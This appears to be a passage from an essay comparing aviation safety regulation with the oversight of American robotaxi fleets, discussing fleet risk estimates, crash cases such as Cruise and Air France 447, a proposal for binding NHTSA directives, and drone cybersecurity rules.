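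Almost 20 months passed between the Canadian order and the American deadline. A robotaxi operator could send a software correction to its whole fleet in a day, but if its cars had the same flaw, mechanics would have to fit a lock to the port on every car. Unlike a quick update from the manufacturer, the directive also obliges every owner to act and gives the authority a deadline to enforce.

An authority that sets a deadline has to judge the risk to the fleet while owners carry out the work. Suppose a flaw causes a fatal accident once in ten million flight hours, and 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year. If nobody corrects it, the expected number of accidents is

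1,000 × 3,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.3 a year.

If owners correct the aircraft at a steady pace over two years, the fleet flies 3 million more hours with the flaw, and the expected number of accidents before the work is finished is again 0.3. A six-month deadline reduces that number to 0.075. The authority can compare these figures with the cost of taking aircraft out of service sooner.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed failure rate, which may be based on a single accident, and for a security flaw there may be no rate to use. The expected number of accidents also doesn't show how many aircraft one attacker could reach. These limits hardly mattered for the Bombardier jets, because the locks were so cheap that even a small risk justified them. They would matter if the only remedy were to stop a whole robotaxi service.

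Authorities can ground an entire aircraft type, as they did with hundreds of Boeing 737 MAXs. A calculation of fleet risk cannot make up for a mistake like Boeing's misclassification of a flight control function if it uses the same classification.

Some corrections after a crash extend beyond the aircraft type involved. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes the response to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mistakenly held the aircraft in a stall. The search for the fuselage took two years and cost an estimated $40 million. Airbus then replaced the speed sensors on its A330s and A340s, other manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions, and authorities required airline pilots worldwide to train for high-altitude stalls. The sensor tests and pilot training also helped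 airlines that had never flown the type that crashed.

### Seven differences on the road

Robotaxis differ from airliners in ways that affect which of these methods would work.

| | Airliners | American robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Many airlines fly the same type | One operator runs the whole fleet |
| When automation fails | Pilots take over | The car stops or asks remote staff for help |
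| Isolation | Special conditions protect flight controls from outside networks | The car exchanges data with the back end throughout the trip |
| Software changes | Infrequent, with training for pilots after larger ones | Frequent, and the same release reaches every car of a type |
| Approval before service | The FAA reviews the design and the tests | The maker certifies the car, and some states require permits |
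| Crash investigation | Independent investigators publish their findings | Mostly the company's own account |
| Lessons | Directives and confidential reports reach other airlines | A recall covers one company's vehicles |

A fleet with one operator is easier to correct, because nobody has to find hundreds of owners and persuade each to book a mechanic. But when many airlines fly the same aircraft type, each with its own ground staff and servers, a failure at one airline doesn't ground the others' aircraft. A robotaxi fleet gets that protection only if the operator divides its back-end systems.

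In *Self Driving Safety Steps Into The Unknown*, Christopher Hart argues that road automation faces problems aviation never had to solve. Hart chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American accident investigator, and later advised Uber on resuming road tests after its fatal crash in Arizona. He has experience of both industries, but he also has a possible conflict of interest because the self-driving industry has paid him.

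Hart's main concern is what happens when automation meets something its designers did not foresee. In 1989 an airliner lost all its hydraulics over Iowa, and its pilots reached an airport but could not land safely. Engineers later developed automation that could have landed that aircraft, but they already knew what had broken. In 2009 pilots landed on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines. Hart doubts that automation could handle such failures unless its designers knew their nature in advance, which is why airliners still have pilots. A driverless car needs what he calls a "graceful exit", a safe way out of an unforeseen failure, and he considered it highly unlikely that the technology of the time could provide one.

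Robotaxis have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, so Hart's doubt was too pessimistic about ordinary failures. A car can also stop, which the pilots over the Hudson could not do. But his doubt fits fleets fairly well, because the cars in Wuhan did stop and left people stuck on an elevated highway.

Hart also expects software updates to have unintended consequences. Aviation designers test changes with pilots in realistic simulators. He thinks streets are too varied to simulate as realistically, so carmakers have to test on the road.

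Approval time is another obstacle. Universal Avionics applied to install its data unit in February 2024, and the FAA issued the special conditions 54 weeks later. An operator releasing software weekly would have released 54 versions by then. The comparison is a little unfair, since the FAA writes special conditions for new features and not for every release, but it shows why a regulator can hardly use aviation's process to approve each robotaxi update. The regulator could instead approve the operator's process for testing and releasing updates, and individually examine only those that change something important. UN Regulation No. 156 already follows this pattern for carmakers.

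Hart predicted that autonomous vehicles would be much more exposed to cyberattack than airliners. Their makers must protect the original software, every update, the combination of the two, the channel that delivers updates and the data that cars send back. But by 2024, the FAA's list of weak points for airliners included field-loaded software, maintenance laptops, airport gate networks, mobile networks and satellite links. Airliners now have many of the same entry points as autonomous vehicles, but a robotaxi fleet uses them constantly, and its software may change from week to week.

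### A directive for every operator

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi braked but ran over her. Its software didn't detect that she was trapped underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report, lost its permit, and eventually closed. Eight months after that crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over with the barrier hooked onto it, and scraped five parked vehicles.

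Bauranov, a consultant and former aviation safety researcher, uses the two incidents, in which cars hit something and kept moving, to argue that American rules treat each company's failures as that company's business. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall of vehicles with the same defect, but Bauranov says it lacks the FAA's power to identify an unsafe behaviour and make a whole industry address it.

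Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA issue directives that bind every operator. When one company's cars showed a dangerous behaviour, NHTSA would describe it and set a deadline for every other company to test its own cars for it, correct any that shared it and demonstrate the result. The directive would not prescribe how to write the software. He also proposes common categories for incidents, reports on close calls and remote takeovers as well as crashes, and independent public analysis of the most serious cases.

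The proposal goes further than the comparison with airworthiness directives suggests. The Bombardier directive applied only to listed models and serial numbers, so owners of other aircraft had no duty to check their ports. A closer precedent is a general rule, such as the FAA's new requirement that radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, withstand interference from wireless networks. That rule covers all aircraft with radio altimeters. But airlines have until December 2030 to comply, and most other aircraft until October 2034, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026), a machine-written summary that lists related rules. Bauranov wants the speed of a directive with the reach of a general rule, and Congress would have to decide whether to give NHTSA both.

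His focus on behaviour would suit fleet failures. After the blackout in San Francisco, a directive could have required every operator to show that, even when no remote agent answers, its cars can cross a junction whose traffic lights are out. After Zoox recalled its robotaxis for not recognising smoke, other operators would have had to test their cars for the same fault. Baidu has still not said what stopped its cars in Wuhan, but a regulator could have issued a directive knowing only that cars stop in live lanes when they lose contact.

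Competition makes it harder for carmakers to share safety information. Airlines can share what went wrong fairly freely because they do not advertise that they are safer than their rivals. Carmakers compete on safety, and Hart warns that they could lose an advantage and face antitrust problems by sharing information. He suggests common minimum standards, with companies competing over how best to meet them. Bauranov's directives would fit that arrangement because they would specify the result and let each company choose the method.

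Waymo provides more than 95% of robotaxi rides in the United States, by Bauranov's count, so coordinating the industry should be easy, but most of the lessons would come from one company. NHTSA also lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, which makes it hard for the agency to take on new duties. Some operators share very little, and Tesla's incident summaries in the agency's database are redacted.

Bauranov is concerned with accidents, and applying the same approach to attacks would require one change. Announcing a security flaw in one fleet could show attackers how to get into another before its operator had corrected it. One possible solution is to do what the FAA did with the Bombardier jets, when it ordered known owners to act seven months before it published the directive. The secrecy may have achieved little in that case because Canada had already issued its own order. There are only a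 handful of robotaxi operators, so NHTSA could tell them all about a flaw privately within a day and publish it once they had corrected it.

Confidential reporting would help too. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to report close calls without fear of punishment to a system run by NASA, which is not their regulator. Robotaxi staff have nothing similar, according to Bauranov. A remote agent who notices a command that nobody on the shift sent might be the first to see an intrusion, and could have reason to fear telling their employer.

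The NTSB investigated the Uber crash in Arizona, so Bauranov's claim that the industry has no independent investigation is slightly too strong. But no comparable public investigation has explained the stoppage in Wuhan, where a whole service failed without any deaths. Under aviation's approach, such a failure would deserve study before it led to a death.

### Drones without a pilot aboard

Drones that fly beyond their operator's sight are aircraft, but like robotaxis they have nobody on board who can take over, and one operator may run many of them over a network. The FAA's treatment of these fleets is therefore a better comparison for robotaxis than its treatment of airliners. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* summarises the cybersecurity rules that the FAA and TSA have proposed for these drones.

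Manufacturers would have to protect a drone's equipment, systems and networks from IUEI, the same term that the FAA uses for airliners. Operators would have to report security incidents and include specified details. Companies that provide services to operators would also have to report incidents, but the proposal doesn't specify what their reports must contain, only that the form be "acceptable to" the head of the FAA.

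The proposal would require service companies to report incidents themselves, and this is the part most worth copying for cars. A robotaxi may depend on a contractor's server, just as a drone operator may depend on another company's computers. UN Regulation No. 155 applies to such contractors only through the vehicle's manufacturer, which may not learn of an intrusion until the contractor chooses to disclose it.
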